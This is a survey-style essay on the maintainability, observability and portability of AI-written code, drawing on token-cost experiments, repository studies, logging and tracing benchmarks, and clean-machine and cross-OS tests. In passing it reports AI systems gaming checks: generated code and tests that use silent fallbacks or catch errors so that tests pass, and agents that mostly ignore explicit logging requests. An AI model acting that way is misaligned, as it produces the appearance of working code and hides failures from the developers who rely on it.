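The usual measures of maintainability all rest on human limits, such as losing track of long functions or forgetting that a rule exists in two places. An agent can read thousands of lines in seconds and make tedious edits without tiring, so a company could reasonably decide to stop paying for tidy code. It might also expect to clean up later at little cost. *Software Design in the Agentic Age*, a July 2026 essay by a practitioner, describes a clean-up method in which one agent writes working code, a strict static analysis tool lists the code smells, a second agent decides which are worth fixing, and a third fixes them one at a time. Developers who had tried agentic clean-up seemed satisfied with the quality. The method needs thorough tests to show whether a clean-up has changed what the program does.

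Sonar's *A cleaner codebase results in less token usage* reports 660 trials in which Claude Code attempted the same tasks in clean and messy versions of projects. Pass rates differed by only 0.9 percentage points, which Sonar attributes to noise. In the clean versions, agents used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and returned about a third less often to files they had already edited. Some tasks took 40% fewer input tokens in the clean version, while a few took slightly more. Sonar's finding that clean code does not help agents finish their tasks is more credible because it runs against the company's commercial interest.

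In *Unhealthy code is burning your token usage*, CodeScene, which also sells tools for checking code, reports a higher figure of up to 50% more tokens on unhealthy code in C++, Java and Python. The tasks were writing tests and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does), and refactoring naturally takes more work on worse code. Code health also affects how many tokens a review uses. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 465 pull requests by agents, sampled by both health and size so that large changes would not be mistaken for unhealthy ones.

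The largest saving comes from a single project. A technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks had agents write an application of about 150,000 lines, almost none of which the technologist read. One file, which handled database access, grew to 17,155 lines. *The Economic Benefit of Refactoring* (2026) describes refactoring this file in 15 steps. Before the first step and after each one, a fresh agent added the same small feature, which recorded the items a user was watching, and the technologist then discarded the change. Since a fresh agent remembers nothing of earlier attempts, practice could not explain any improvement.

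| Stage | Lines in largest file | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before refactoring | 17,155 | 159,564 | 1,705 | 342 |
| After removing repeated code (step 6) | 16,469 | 171,251 | 2,036 | 1,353 |
| After step 14 | 7,225 | 107,205 | 2,453 | 523 |
| After the last split (step 15) | 3,695 | 27,360 | 2,113 | 454 |

Input tokens, the text that the agent reads, fell by 83%. The agent wrote about as much code as before, and the total length of the database code barely changed. Input tokens fell because the file was divided, which let the agent find and read only the relevant part. Removing repeated code did not reduce token use by itself, but it prepared the file for the split. The change also took no less time, which the technologist attributes partly to slow test runs.

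The saving was about 40 cents per change. The technologist did not measure how many tokens the refactoring used but estimates no more than five million. If all tokens cost the same, the savings would cover the cost of the refactoring within 38 changes to that part of the program. The token counts are rough because the technologist took the number of characters each agent reported reading and divided it by four. The result also comes from one change to one exceptionally large file, so it describes an extreme case.

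The same experiment is evidence against the idea that agents will clean up their own code. The technologist's usual process already included a refactoring step, yet the file had reached 17,155 lines. Claude needed a person to point it towards suitable improvements, and on its first pass it skipped the most valuable one, which was to split the largest part into smaller files. The developers in the essay were satisfied, but their method begins with a list of specific faults from a static analysis tool, which may be the guidance that Claude lacked.

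The evidence so far mostly supports the objection for single tasks. Agents finish them about as often in messy code as in clean code, though they usually use somewhat more tokens in messy code. But both Sonar and Thoughtworks tested one change at a time and started each agent from the same code, so neither measured what happens when untidiness builds up over dozens of changes. People also still need to read the code. Even Claude Opus 5.5 failed in more than four-fifths of its attempts at the long tasks in *Multi-step SWE*, and when an agent gets stuck, a developer has to find the fault in the code it has written.

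Duplicated logic, such as the `clean_email` helper, is also a risk whether a person or an agent maintains the code. A larger token budget only helps if the agent has a reason to search for a second copy.

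## Repository histories after AI adoption

Experiments on extending code use tasks that researchers set, whereas public repositories hold years of changes that developers chose to keep, repair or delete. Repositories record who submitted each commit, but not whether that person typed the code, accepted it from a model or rewrote a model's draft. Researchers therefore look for visible traces of AI use, such as a label on a commit, a comment in a file or a settings file for an AI tool. Each trace identifies different developers and projects, which partly explains why the studies disagree.

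### Commits that name an AI tool

Some coding tools identify themselves in Git commits through a bot account, the tool's email address or a co-author credit. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used these signatures to collect 302,579 commits by GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin from 6,299 GitHub projects. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the commits by hand and confirmed the attribution of 99. They could not check the last because its project was no longer available.

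The researchers ran static analysis tools on the code before and after each commit. They counted an issue as introduced if it was new and lay on a changed line. In the paper's October 2026 revision, 9.1% of commits introduced at least one issue. Earlier versions have different rates per commit. The rate ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini in the October revision, though developers may have given the tools different kinds of work.

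Of the 484,366 issues, 89.3% were code smells, 6.0% were correctness errors and 4.7% were security problems. The share of smells is high partly because static analysis has many rules about untidy code but cannot detect most wrong results. About 14% of the issues in a hand-checked sample were false alarms. Ten in eleven commits introduced no issues, while the rest introduced an average of 17.5 each.

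The most common smell, with 41,374 cases, was code that catches errors too broadly. In ArchiveBox, a tool for archiving web pages, Claude Code wrapped the loading of a file in `except: pass`, which hides errors, as similar lines hid failed saves in the customer-records function. It also opened the file without naming a text encoding, so the same code may read the file differently on another system. The project fixed the error handling within hours. Other faults last much longer. In December 2024, Devin added a web request with no time limit to another project, which can leave the program waiting forever if the server does not answer. The fault was still there in the latest version that Liu and colleagues examined.

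Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% survived to the latest version of the project.

| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |

Old issues were about as likely to survive as recent ones. Nearly four-fifths of the issues from the last three months were already gone, so most removals probably happen early and the remaining issues tend to stay. But the age groups contain different projects and models, so the table does not follow one set of issues over time. An issue also counts as gone if someone deleted or rewrote the file for an unrelated reason.

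The 22.7% may understate how often issues from a typical commit persist. The researchers tested their tracking by judging 99 sampled issues by hand, and their reported accuracy figures imply that 48 of these had survived. The rates may differ because deleting a single file can remove all of the hundreds of issues that one commit added, which lowers the overall rate.

The same commits fixed 439,817 code smells and introduced 432,748, a net reduction of about 7,000. But they introduced about 1.5 security problems for every one they fixed. The number of surviving issues passed 100,000 by February 2026, but this mostly reflects the growing use of the tools, since almost half of the commits were less than three months old.

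Liu and colleagues did not compare AI commits with human ones, because many commits without an AI label also contain AI-written code. Their study therefore shows which faults AI commits introduce and how long those faults last, but not whether people would have introduced fewer.

### AI-written files and their human neighbours

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) provides a human baseline. The researchers searched GitHub for files with comments crediting a model with the code. They used rules to remove comments about other uses, such as a program that sends requests to ChatGPT, and had a language model judge the unclear cases. An earlier version of the paper reports 19,816 such files. In hand-checked samples of 100, the rules classified 88 files correctly and the language model 85, so roughly one file in eight may not belong in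 the AI group.

The researchers then matched each AI file with up to two human-written files of similar size from the same project and in the same language. In the newest version of the paper, the human-written files predate AI coding tools, so they are very unlikely to contain unlabelled AI code.

The two groups hardly differed in size or complexity. The earlier version reported an average cyclomatic complexity of 2.62 per function for AI code and 2.47 for human code. This difference is statistically significant because there were so many files, but it makes no practical difference. CodeQL, a static analysis tool that looks mainly for security faults, gave 10.04 warnings per thousand lines of AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rate of high-risk warnings was almost the same for both.

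Copies of other code made up 27.6% of the lines in the human files, compared with 14.3% in the AI files. The figures in the earlier version were 25.9% and 18.7%, a smaller gap in the same direction. Most of the copies were in separate files, and the researchers suggest that people reuse templates and shared utilities while a model writes each piece from scratch. Each AI file could have two human counterparts from the same project, which gave the human group more chances to contain copies. The researchers still found more copying in the human code when they used only one counterpart for each AI file.

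This finding is compatible with developers' complaints about duplication, because a clone detector detects matching text and can miss a lot of duplicated logic. If a model writes `clean_email` in a project that already has `normalize_email`, and the two helpers do the same job with different code, the detector counts the new one as original.

In the same study, AI-involved and human code needed similar amounts of further work in the first seven days after a commit. Over 30 and 90 days, developers returned to the AI-involved code more often, changed more lines and took longer to stop changing it. It was also slightly more likely to receive a commit described as a fix. The averages were low, which suggests that a minority of commits needed most of the extra work.

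Follow-up edits are an ambiguous sign of quality, because developers revisit both faulty code and new code that is still growing. The matching is also a problem if the human files date from before AI tools, because their 90-day windows then fall in earlier years, when the project may have been more or less active.

### Difference-in-differences and the Cursor study

Comparing files within a project does not show whether AI changed the project as a whole. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) follows projects before and after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Teams can store instructions for Cursor in a `.cursorrules` file or a `.cursor` folder, so the first commit that touches either one gives an approximate adoption date. The researchers found 806 such projects with at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. Most adopted Cursor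 between August 2024 and March 2025.

An active project gathers more code and more warnings whether or not its developers use Cursor, so a before-and-after comparison would be misleading. He and colleagues instead used difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group over the same period. If warnings rise by 50% in projects that adopt Cursor and by 20% in similar projects that do not, the estimated effect is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, or 25% more warnings than the adopters would have had without Cursor.

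This comparison works only if, without Cursor, the adopters would have changed at the same rate as the other projects. Nobody can observe that, but He and colleagues tried to make it plausible by choosing 1,380 comparison projects in the same languages whose recent activity made them about as likely to adopt Cursor. They also checked that the two groups had followed similar trends in the months before adoption. Since projects adopted Cursor at different times, the researchers fitted a model to the months without Cursor, used it to predict each adopter's later months, and compared the predictions with what happened.

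| Outcome | Average effect of adoption | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added | +28.6% | Yes |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55.4% more commits. By the third month these gains had disappeared, but warnings and complexity remained higher.

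Much of this increase came from added code. He et al. measured each codebase's total warnings and total cognitive complexity, both of which grow as a project adds code. In a second analysis that accounted for codebase size and the pace of development, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but adopters' code was still about 9% more complex. The 9% is therefore closer to a difference in how the code was written than the 41.6% increase in total complexity.

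More warnings and complexity in one month also predicted fewer added lines in the next, which suggests that untidy code slows a project. But He and colleagues calculate that complexity would have to triple, or warnings increase fivefold, to cancel Cursor's gain in speed. They think the gain more likely faded because many developers became frustrated and used Cursor less. The gain persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor settings, though people probably edit settings most when they are busy.

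A settings file shows that someone set up Cursor, but not that the whole team kept using it. When He and colleagues kept only projects in which the people who edited those files made at least 80% of commits, the rises in warnings and complexity were larger, which supports the idea that Cursor caused them. The comparison projects, and the adopters before they switched, may also have used Copilot or ChatGPT without leaving a trace, so the study measures the effect of adding Cursor to the usual mix of tools rather than the effect of AI compared with none.

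### Industry figures

Two companies have published widely quoted figures, and both sell products that their findings help promote. GitClear, which sells software for measuring developers' work, covered 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026 in its June 2026 report. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) describes the main results.

| Measure | What it counts | Change |
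|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | Code that developers move or reorganise | −70% |
| Legacy refactoring | Updates to code untouched for more than a year | −74% |
| Duplication | Repeats of five or more meaningful lines in a row | +81% |
| Functional connectivity | Calls from new code to other functions | −35% |
| Error masking | Constructs that catch or suppress errors | +47% |

Calls to other functions and duplicated blocks relate directly to the `clean_email` problem, because a model that writes its own helper does not call the project's existing one. The rise in error masking matters mainly for observability.

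These figures compare earlier years with later ones and don't separate AI code from human code. According to LeadDev, AI-assisted commits make up a quarter of the total. If they were about as large as other commits and contained no refactoring, refactoring would fall by only 25%. The remaining drop must come from larger AI commits, unlabelled AI use or a change in how people work. Similarly, AI commits alone could account for the 81% rise in duplication only if they contained more than four times as much duplication as other commits.

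The share of refactoring may also be falling because teams are changing more code overall, even if they refactor as much as before. GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* expresses an earlier version of this measure as a percentage of all changed code, which fell from 25% in 2021 to less than 10% in 2025. Suppose a team moves ten of every 100 lines it changes. If AI helps it change 333 lines in the same time and it still moves ten, its refactoring share falls by 70%. The team would still have more than three times as much changed code to maintain with the same amount of refactoring. Mackay (2026), in *AI is writing more code than ever, but is it good enough?*, an article written for a software-quality company, makes a similar point and argues that teams are neglecting maintenance, not that AI writes bad code. GitClear's chief executive told LeadDev that duplication had recently risen more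 slowly.

GitClear found a rise in duplication and the Cursor study found no significant change, but they define duplication differently. SonarQube, which He and colleagues used in the Cursor study, usually ignores repeats shorter than ten statements or 100 tokens. GitClear counts any repeat of at least five lines. A model that often repeats six or seven lines would raise GitClear's figure without changing SonarQube's.

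*Our new report* (2025), by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, compared 470 open-source pull requests. The 320 with signs of AI co-authorship averaged 10.83 issues each, and the other 150 averaged 6.45. Readability problems were more than three times as common in the AI group, and gaps in error handling nearly twice as common. Performance problems were rare, but about eight times as many AI requests as others had excessive input and output operations, such as repeatedly reading the same file.

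CodeRabbit assumed that every pull request without a sign of AI was human work, and admits that it cannot guarantee this. Mislabelled AI requests would tend to make the measured difference smaller than the real one. For example, if 30% of the supposedly human requests were AI work of the same quality as the labelled ones, the true human average would be about 4.6 issues, and the ratio would rise from 1.7 to 2.4. Counting issues per request could instead exaggerate the difference, because if AI requests were longer, they would contain more issues even at the same rate per line. The large-scale repository study counted warnings per thousand lines and found fewer in AI code, although the two studies also used different tools and counted different faults.

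### Selection, missing labels and older models

Developers choose whether to use AI and what to use it for, and repositories don't record why. In GitClear's research, heavy AI users produced four to ten times as much durable code as non-users, but GitClear attributes the fourfold gain partly to who those users are. Developers who were already productive may adopt AI more eagerly, so crediting the tool with all their output would exaggerate its effect. Developers' choices could also make AI look worse if they tend to use it on prototypes that nobody intends to maintain.

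AI-involved and human commits also differ in their tasks. In the large-scale repository study, AI-involved commits changed fewer files and lines than human commits, and a smaller share of them fell in the 30 days before a release (62.2%, compared with 69.4%), apparently because developers were more cautious about using AI when stability mattered most. Difference-in-differences removes fixed differences between projects, such as a team's general standards, but not the effects of changes that coincide with adoption. If a team adopts Cursor because it is about to build a large new feature, the estimated effect of Cursor will include the complexity added by that feature.

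Unlabelled AI code makes any comparison group of human-written code unreliable unless the code predates AI tools. Estimates of how much code is AI-generated vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) puts the AI-generated share of enterprise code in production at 1.9%, while GitClear's figure is a quarter of commits. Most of a large company's production code is years old, so AI can account for a large share of new commits but a small share of the total. Software Improvement Group, which assesses software quality for clients, also reports that AI-generated code is less maintainable than human code, especially in large systems.

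Developers who label their AI code may also not be typical AI users. Someone who writes "generated by ChatGPT" above a function may have pasted it in unchanged, while someone who rewrote a model's draft would probably leave no comment. Studies of merged code also miss the suggestions that developers rejected. Repository histories show what models and people produce together, so careful review can make a model seem better than it is.

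The available data cover older tools than the ones developers use now. The Cursor study ends in August 2025, and ChatGPT and other general-purpose models account for most of the files in the large-scale repository study. The newest commits that Liu and colleagues analysed date from early 2026, several generations before the models that now lead the coding benchmarks. Any study that follows code for a year will describe models that developers have mostly stopped using. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a study of technical debt across software releases, argues that earlier research concentrated on static measures and short-term results, and that the long-term effects on maintenance remain poorly understood.

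## Tests of logging and telemetry

Repository histories cannot measure whether operators could find the cause of a failure from what the code records, though GitClear's rising count of error-masking code hints at a problem. There is much less evidence on this than on speed or maintainability. It comes mainly from benchmarks in which models predict where developers put log messages, one study of logging in agents' pull requests, and a 23-task benchmark on adding traces. None measured how quickly an engineer could diagnose a failure in the resulting code.

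### A failing request with and without a record

Suppose that a shop's order service asks a separate pricing service what each item costs:

```python
def place_order(order):
    try:
        price = get_price(order["item"])
    except Exception:
        price = 0
    return save_order(order, price)
```

The pricing service's database runs out of connections, the lookup fails, and the customer gets a lamp for free. The order service records an ordinary order with a price of zero but does not record the failure. Someone who finds the order weeks later cannot tell whether the price was due to a gift, a data-entry mistake or a fault.

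An observable version records the failure and passes the error on to the caller:

```python
def place_order(order):
    with tracer.start_as_current_span("place_order"):
        try:
            price = get_price(order["item"])
        except PriceServiceError:
            price_failures.add(1)
            log.error("Price lookup failed: order=%s item=%s",
                      order["id"], order["item"])
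            raise
        return save_order(order, price)
```

The log now contains `ERROR Price lookup failed: order=8841 item=lamp-3`, which identifies the order. The metric `price_failures` counts the failures, so an operator can set an alert for a sudden rise. The trace shows where the request went wrong:

| Step | Service | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `place_order` | Orders | 3,040 ms | Error |
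| `GET /price` | Pricing | 3,020 ms | Error |
| Database query | Pricing | 3,000 ms | Timed out waiting for a connection |

To produce this table, the order service has to send the trace's identifier with its request, and the pricing service has to record its own steps under the same identifier.

*LLM4Log* (2026), a survey of research on language models and logs, lists three decisions involved in writing every log line: where to put it, which severity level to give it, and what message and variables to include. In the example, the line belongs in the error handler. Its level should be "error", because many production systems discard "debug" messages. It should include the order number, because otherwise an engineer would know that a lookup had failed but not which customer it affected.

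### Guessing where developers log

Most benchmarks of logging test whether a model can restore a log statement removed from a developer's code. LogBench contains 3,870 Java methods with 6,849 log statements, according to *Assessing and Advancing Benchmarks for Evaluating Large Language Models in Software Engineering* (2025). A second version rewrites the surrounding code without changing its behaviour, so that models cannot rely on having memorised it. The eleven models tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarCoder, were given the position of the missing line and had to choose only its log level and content.

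Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive*, also tested where models place log statements. Their benchmark, MultiLogBench, draws on 60 well-known projects in Java, Python, Go, C++, JavaScript and C#. The prompt tells the model that a function lacks a log statement, shows it one similar function with its logging intact, and asks it to add the missing line. A position counts as correct if it is in the same block of code as the developer's and no more than one line away. The researchers scored the statement's content only when its position was correct.

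The study tested seven models on 6,419 removed log statements and on 744 cases from the projects' histories in which a developer had changed a function only by adding a log statement. In those cases, the model saw the function as it stood before the addition. The figures below are averages across the models and languages.

| Measure | Removed statements | Statements developers added later |
|---|---|---|
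| Correct position | 52% | 38% |
| Same logging object or macro as the developer | 91% | 71% |
| Similarity of message text (0 to 1) | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Overlap of logged variables (0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.61 |

For the removed logging statements, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct position about 70% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 57% and GPT-5.4 49%. Models did best inside error handlers (60%) and worst inside loops (25%), where a log message might describe each item, an unusual item or overall progress.

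These scores measure agreement with one developer, not usefulness. A log statement placed two lines from the original might help an operator just as much, yet it scores zero. More than half of Kimi K2.5's position failures came from adding several log statements where the benchmark expected one. Zhong and colleagues rewrote the code in the 744 historical cases to check for memorisation, and the scores barely changed. They did not repeat this check on the removed statements, so memorised code from well-known projects such as Apache Kafka may have raised those scores.

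Generated log statements match the developer's exactly even less often. *Leveraging Language Models for Log Statement Generation in Multilingual Scenarios* (2026) compared three specialised logging tools across five languages. The best, UniLog, reproduced the developer's whole statement 20.35% of the time.

### Logging in agents' pull requests

A benchmark cannot test whether an agent would add a log line on its own if the prompt points out that one is missing. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* instead compares 4,550 pull requests by agents with 3,276 by people in the same 81 projects. The researchers searched each change for logging calls, and in a manual check of 380 changes, 96% of the matches were real.

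Agents changed logging less often than people in 45 of the 77 projects with any logging changes, and more often in 29. In the typical project, agents changed logging about 16% less often. Across all the projects, 20.7% of the agents' pull requests and 23.4% of people's touched logging. Part of this modest gap may exist because the agents' changes were usually smaller, which gave them fewer occasions to log. Where both groups changed logging, agents changed about 30% more log statements per thousand lines, but the difference nearly vanished among large changes.

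The agents' log messages were about as long as human ones, and the agents logged errors in much the same places as humans did. They were less likely to log normal events, such as a completed operation. Engineers often need those records to see what happened before a failure.

Agents usually did not follow explicit requests for logging. Of 1,308 agent pull requests with a visible issue or project instruction file, only 61 came with an instruction about logging. The study's headline figure, a 67% failure rate, matches the results for just 15 requests in issue descriptions, of which agents fulfilled five. Agents also followed three of 36 requests in instruction files to add logging. Some of those were probably standing rules that did not apply to every change, so this result may overstate how often agents failed to comply. The technology leaders who tell AI to build in logs should still check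 that it has done so.

Later commits revised the logging changes in 77.2% of the agent pull requests that had them, compared with 81.6% of the human ones, so agents' logging did not need correcting unusually often. People made 72.5% of the later edits to agents' log statements. The agents used models of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o generation, which are far behind the best current models.

### Adding traces to a small service

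Traces are harder to add than log lines because several programs have to work together. In January 2026, the software company Quesma released OTelBench, which tests whether agents can add tracing with OpenTelemetry, the open-source standard for collecting logs, metrics and traces. Quesma's *Benchmarking OpenTelemetry* (2026) describes 23 tasks in 11 languages, most of them on services of around 300 lines. The agent works in a Linux terminal and can run its code. Automated tests check the names of the recorded steps, which step called which, and whether the trace identifier passes correctly between services.

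Fourteen models attempted each task three times. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 29% of its runs, GPT-5.2 26%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 22%, Gemini 3 Flash 19% and Grok 4 only 4%. With 69 runs per model, the top score has a standard error of at least five percentage points, so the ranking of the leading models is unreliable.

Many failed solutions compiled and ran. In one task, a test program performed a successful search and then, as a separate action, requested a result with an invalid token. These actions should have produced two traces, but code from some models recorded all the requests in one. An engineer investigating the failed request would then see the unrelated search as part of its history.

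Other failures had more to do with tools than with tracing. Quesma's *Can AI instrument OpenTelemetry?* reports average pass rates of 37% in C++, 20% in Go, and zero in Java, Ruby, Swift and Erlang. The company attributes the Java result to build problems. Most languages had only one or two tasks. Quesma's published example prompt asks for tracing that follows "well-known good practices" without naming the steps to record, so strict tests could also reject a sensible name for a step. Quesma calls the tasks simple for humans but gives no human pass rate.

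The scores are also old. In October 2026, the leaderboard still listed only the original models, although coding agents had improved greatly since January. OTelBench shows that agents in early 2026 often failed at tracing even when asked for it, but not whether current agents still do.

### Failures that the code hides

The first version of `place_order` does more harm than a missing log line, because it turns a failure into a plausible result. Programmers call this a silent fallback. *beware llms pathological guardrailing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar example in which a function returns zero whenever a database query fails. The function logs a warning, but the calling code still cannot distinguish a real zero from a failed query.

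Overly broad error handling was the most common smell in the AI-labelled commits that Liu and colleagues analysed, appearing in at most 9.1% of them. It is unclear whether people do this less often. CodeRabbit found more gaps in error handling in AI pull requests, but *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) lists improper exception handling among the faults more typical of human code.

Ordinary tests miss this fault because they seldom trigger errors. A test of `place_order` normally supplies a working price lookup, so the error handler never runs. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) ran the test suites for 1,877 merged pull requests by agents. The tests missed 81.0% of the lines that agents had added in Python error-handling blocks and 86.0% of those in Java.

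The Java figure is based on only 43 lines, but it contrasts sharply with the 16.1% of Java assignments that tests missed. In Python, tests also missed 63.1% of assignments, so a general lack of testing explains much of the problem there. Dipongkor and colleagues did not measure human pull requests for comparison.

Even when a test triggers the failure, a fallback can help the code pass, because returning zero lets the test continue whereas raising an error would stop it. Generated tests can hide failures in a similar way. *BreakGuard* (2026) used models to write tests that should fail when a library update breaks a program. About 80% of the tests contained assertions, but the models often wrapped the library call in an error handler that caught the failure the test was supposed to report.

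Checking a log takes a deliberate test, such as this one for `place_order`:

```python
def test_failed_lookup_is_logged(monkeypatch, caplog):
    monkeypatch.setattr(orders, "get_price", failing_lookup)
    with pytest.raises(PriceServiceError):
        orders.place_order({"id": 8841, "item": "lamp-3"})
    assert "8841" in caplog.text
```

To test that a program logs a failed price lookup, a developer has to anticipate the failure, replace the lookup with one that always fails, and treat the log as part of the program's required output. Few developers do this, partly because a test of a message's exact wording breaks whenever someone rephrases it. Benchmarks that reuse projects' own tests therefore rarely check logs either. Even FrontierCode's `LOG_WARNING()` task assessed how the code sent its warnings, not whether they would help anyone find a fault.

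Developers can instead prohibit silent fallbacks in the prompt. The standard prompt in OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* forbids broad error handlers and "success-shaped fallbacks", and tells the agent not to return early on invalid input without logging it. The guide does not report how much these rules help. A reply to the LessWrong essay recommends a second pass to have the model find placeholder values in its own code and replace them with descriptive errors, because models often recognise the fault afterwards even when they ignored the instruction at first.

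### Excess logging and logged secrets

Models can also log too much. In *Automated File-Level Logging Generation for Machine Learning Applications using LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o mini added logging to whole files and wrote 5.15 times as many log statements as the developers had. It often put them at the start or end of a function, and they covered only 40.58% of the variables the developers had logged. Agents' pull requests show no comparable excess, perhaps because the agents were rarely asked to add logging. The experiment also used a small model that is now more than two years old.

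Extra log messages slow a program down and make the useful ones harder to find. If the customer-records function logged every row it checked, a file of a million rows would produce a million messages, or 100 megabytes per run at 100 bytes each. An engineer would have to search through them for the one line about a failed save.

Other messages are dangerous because they expose private data. A hurried repair of that function might replace `pass` with `log.error("Could not save %s", unique)`, which would copy every customer's email address into the log, where many more people may be able to read it. Recording the file path, the number of rows and the error would be enough to diagnose the problem. *Towards Secure Logging* (2026) introduces a benchmark for security faults in logging code, but the study of agents' pull requests did not measure how often agents log passwords or personal data.

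## Tests on other machines, platforms and library versions

An ordinary test seldom triggers the error that a log should record, and a test that runs on one computer cannot show how the code behaves on another. Portability faults appear only when something around the program changes. This can be the installed packages, the operating system or processor, the version of a library, or the make of the graphics processor (GPU). The following function adds an order to a table and saves the table. It works on a Linux computer with version 1.3 of the pandas library, but three of these changes break it:

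```python
import os
import pandas as pd

def add_order(orders, new_order):
    orders = orders.append(new_order, ignore_index=True)
    orders.to_csv(f"/tmp/orders-{os.getuid()}.csv", index=False)
    return orders
```

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A clean machine with only Python | The import fails, unless the project's list of dependencies includes pandas |
| Windows | `os.getuid` does not exist there, and usually neither does the `/tmp` folder |
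| pandas 2.0 or later | `append` fails because the library's developers removed it |

### Projects rebuilt on a clean machine

A package manager normally installs the packages a project needs from a list in a file such as Python's `requirements.txt`. In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents write complete lists. They gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini the same 100 prompts for projects in Python, JavaScript and Java. In each prompt, they told the agents to include every dependency and write code that was "100% reproducible". They then tried to run each project on a newly reset Linux machine. Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran without changes. The rate was 89.2% for Python, 61.9% for JavaScript and 44.0% for Java.

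Most of the other 95 projects failed for reasons unrelated to the machine. Fifty had bugs such as uninitialised variables, and 16 were too malformed to run. Ten failed because of missing packages and four because of conflicts with the system. The remaining 15 had assorted problems, including clashes between package versions. Portability faults in a strict sense therefore stopped 14 to 29 of the 300 projects, or 5% to 10%. This range excludes the 50 projects with bugs, though some of those bugs were wrong assumptions about file locations.

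A project can run even if its dependency list is incomplete. One machine-learning project imported NumPy without declaring it, and still ran because its declared packages install NumPy automatically. Such a project works only as long as those packages depend on NumPy.

*Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) repeated the experiment with 50 tasks in each of four languages, now including C++. The projects ran in Linux containers that held little beyond each language's basic tools. Whenever a project failed, a researcher copied the error message into the conversation and let the agent try again, up to ten times.

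The share of projects that ran on the first attempt varied widely by agent and language. Claude's projects did so in 96% of JavaScript tasks and 86% of Python tasks, but in only 36% of C++ tasks and 18% of Java tasks. Gemini's did so in 80% of C++ tasks and 32% of Python tasks. Once given error messages, every agent reached at least 94% in every language, usually within three rounds.

In 28 of its 32 failed first attempts in C++, Claude assumed that the machine already had a system library such as OpenSSL, although the prompt had described a clean machine with only the language's tools. A build file containing `find_package(OpenSSL REQUIRED)` works on a developer's computer that has the library's development files, but stops with an error on one that does not. Claude repaired all 28 projects after seeing the error.

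The two experiments gave conflicting results about which agent is good at which language. All of Gemini's Python projects ran in the first experiment but only 32% ran in the second, while the share of Claude's Java projects that ran fell from 80% to 18%. The tasks differed, and the second prompt required exact versions even for indirect dependencies, where one wrong version number can stop an installation. Neither set of rates is a reliable guide to how often an agent's projects will run elsewhere.

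Agents also add dependencies that a project does not need. On tasks that the researchers judged solvable with a language's standard library alone, Claude declared outside packages 91.8% of the time. Each package must install correctly on any new machine. Claude attempted every task three times and never declared the same packages in all three attempts at a task.

### Other operating systems and processors

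In *An Empirical Analysis of Cross-OS Portability Issues in Python Projects*, Silva, Farahat and d'Amorim (2026) ran the test suites of 500 open-source projects on Linux, macOS and Windows. In 56 projects (11.2%), at least one test gave different results on different systems. The true share of projects with portability problems is probably higher, since the tests do not cover all the code. The study did not separate generated code from human code, so we cannot tell from this figure whether models write more or less portable code than people do.

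The tests, together with a search of developers' bug reports, identified 151 projects with such faults. The largest group, 62 projects, had faults in handling files and folders, and 34 of those had trouble with path separators, which are forward slashes on Linux and backslashes on Windows. Others assumed that every system reads text files in the same encoding, or called functions such as `os.getuid` that Windows lacks. Silva and colleagues looked for relevant rules in six popular static analysis tools and found only one, for files opened without a named encoding. Repository studies that rely on such tools will therefore miss most portability faults.

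Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work in *OS-Bench*. They ran the tests of open-source projects on Linux and Windows and recorded which lines of code ran on only one system. After checking that these lines were specific to that system, they deleted them and asked an agent to restore the missing support. The benchmark has 140 tasks in C, C++, C#, Go and Rust, which involve an average of about 271 lines in seven files. A patch succeeds only if the tests pass on both systems.

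Claude Opus 4.8 did best at restoring Linux support, completing 24 of 91 tasks (26.4%). GPT-5.6 Sol did best on Windows, completing 10 of 49 (20.4%). Both models are about a generation behind the current leaders. Each run had a limit of 100 steps.

The agents worked on one system at a time, and the prompt told them only to make that system's tests pass. When GPT-5.6 Sol restored Linux support using Claude Code, 50 of its 91 patches passed every test on Linux, but only 22 of those also passed on Windows. An agent on Linux cannot run the code that only Windows compiles, so it gets no error message if its patch breaks that code. Jin and colleagues did not establish why each of the 28 patches failed on Windows, and some may have failed for other reasons, such as unreliable tests. The loss was smaller in the opposite direction, where ten of the 13 patches that passed on Windows also passed on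 Linux.

Agents also missed faults on the system they were working on. Jin and colleagues examined 35 runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol's patch failed on Linux. In 18 of them, the agent never touched at least one file with missing code. In 19, its own testing left out tests or build settings that the benchmark required.

There is much less evidence about processors. OS-Bench varies only the operating system, and Silva and colleagues found just three projects with precompiled packages built for the wrong type of processor.

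### Other library versions

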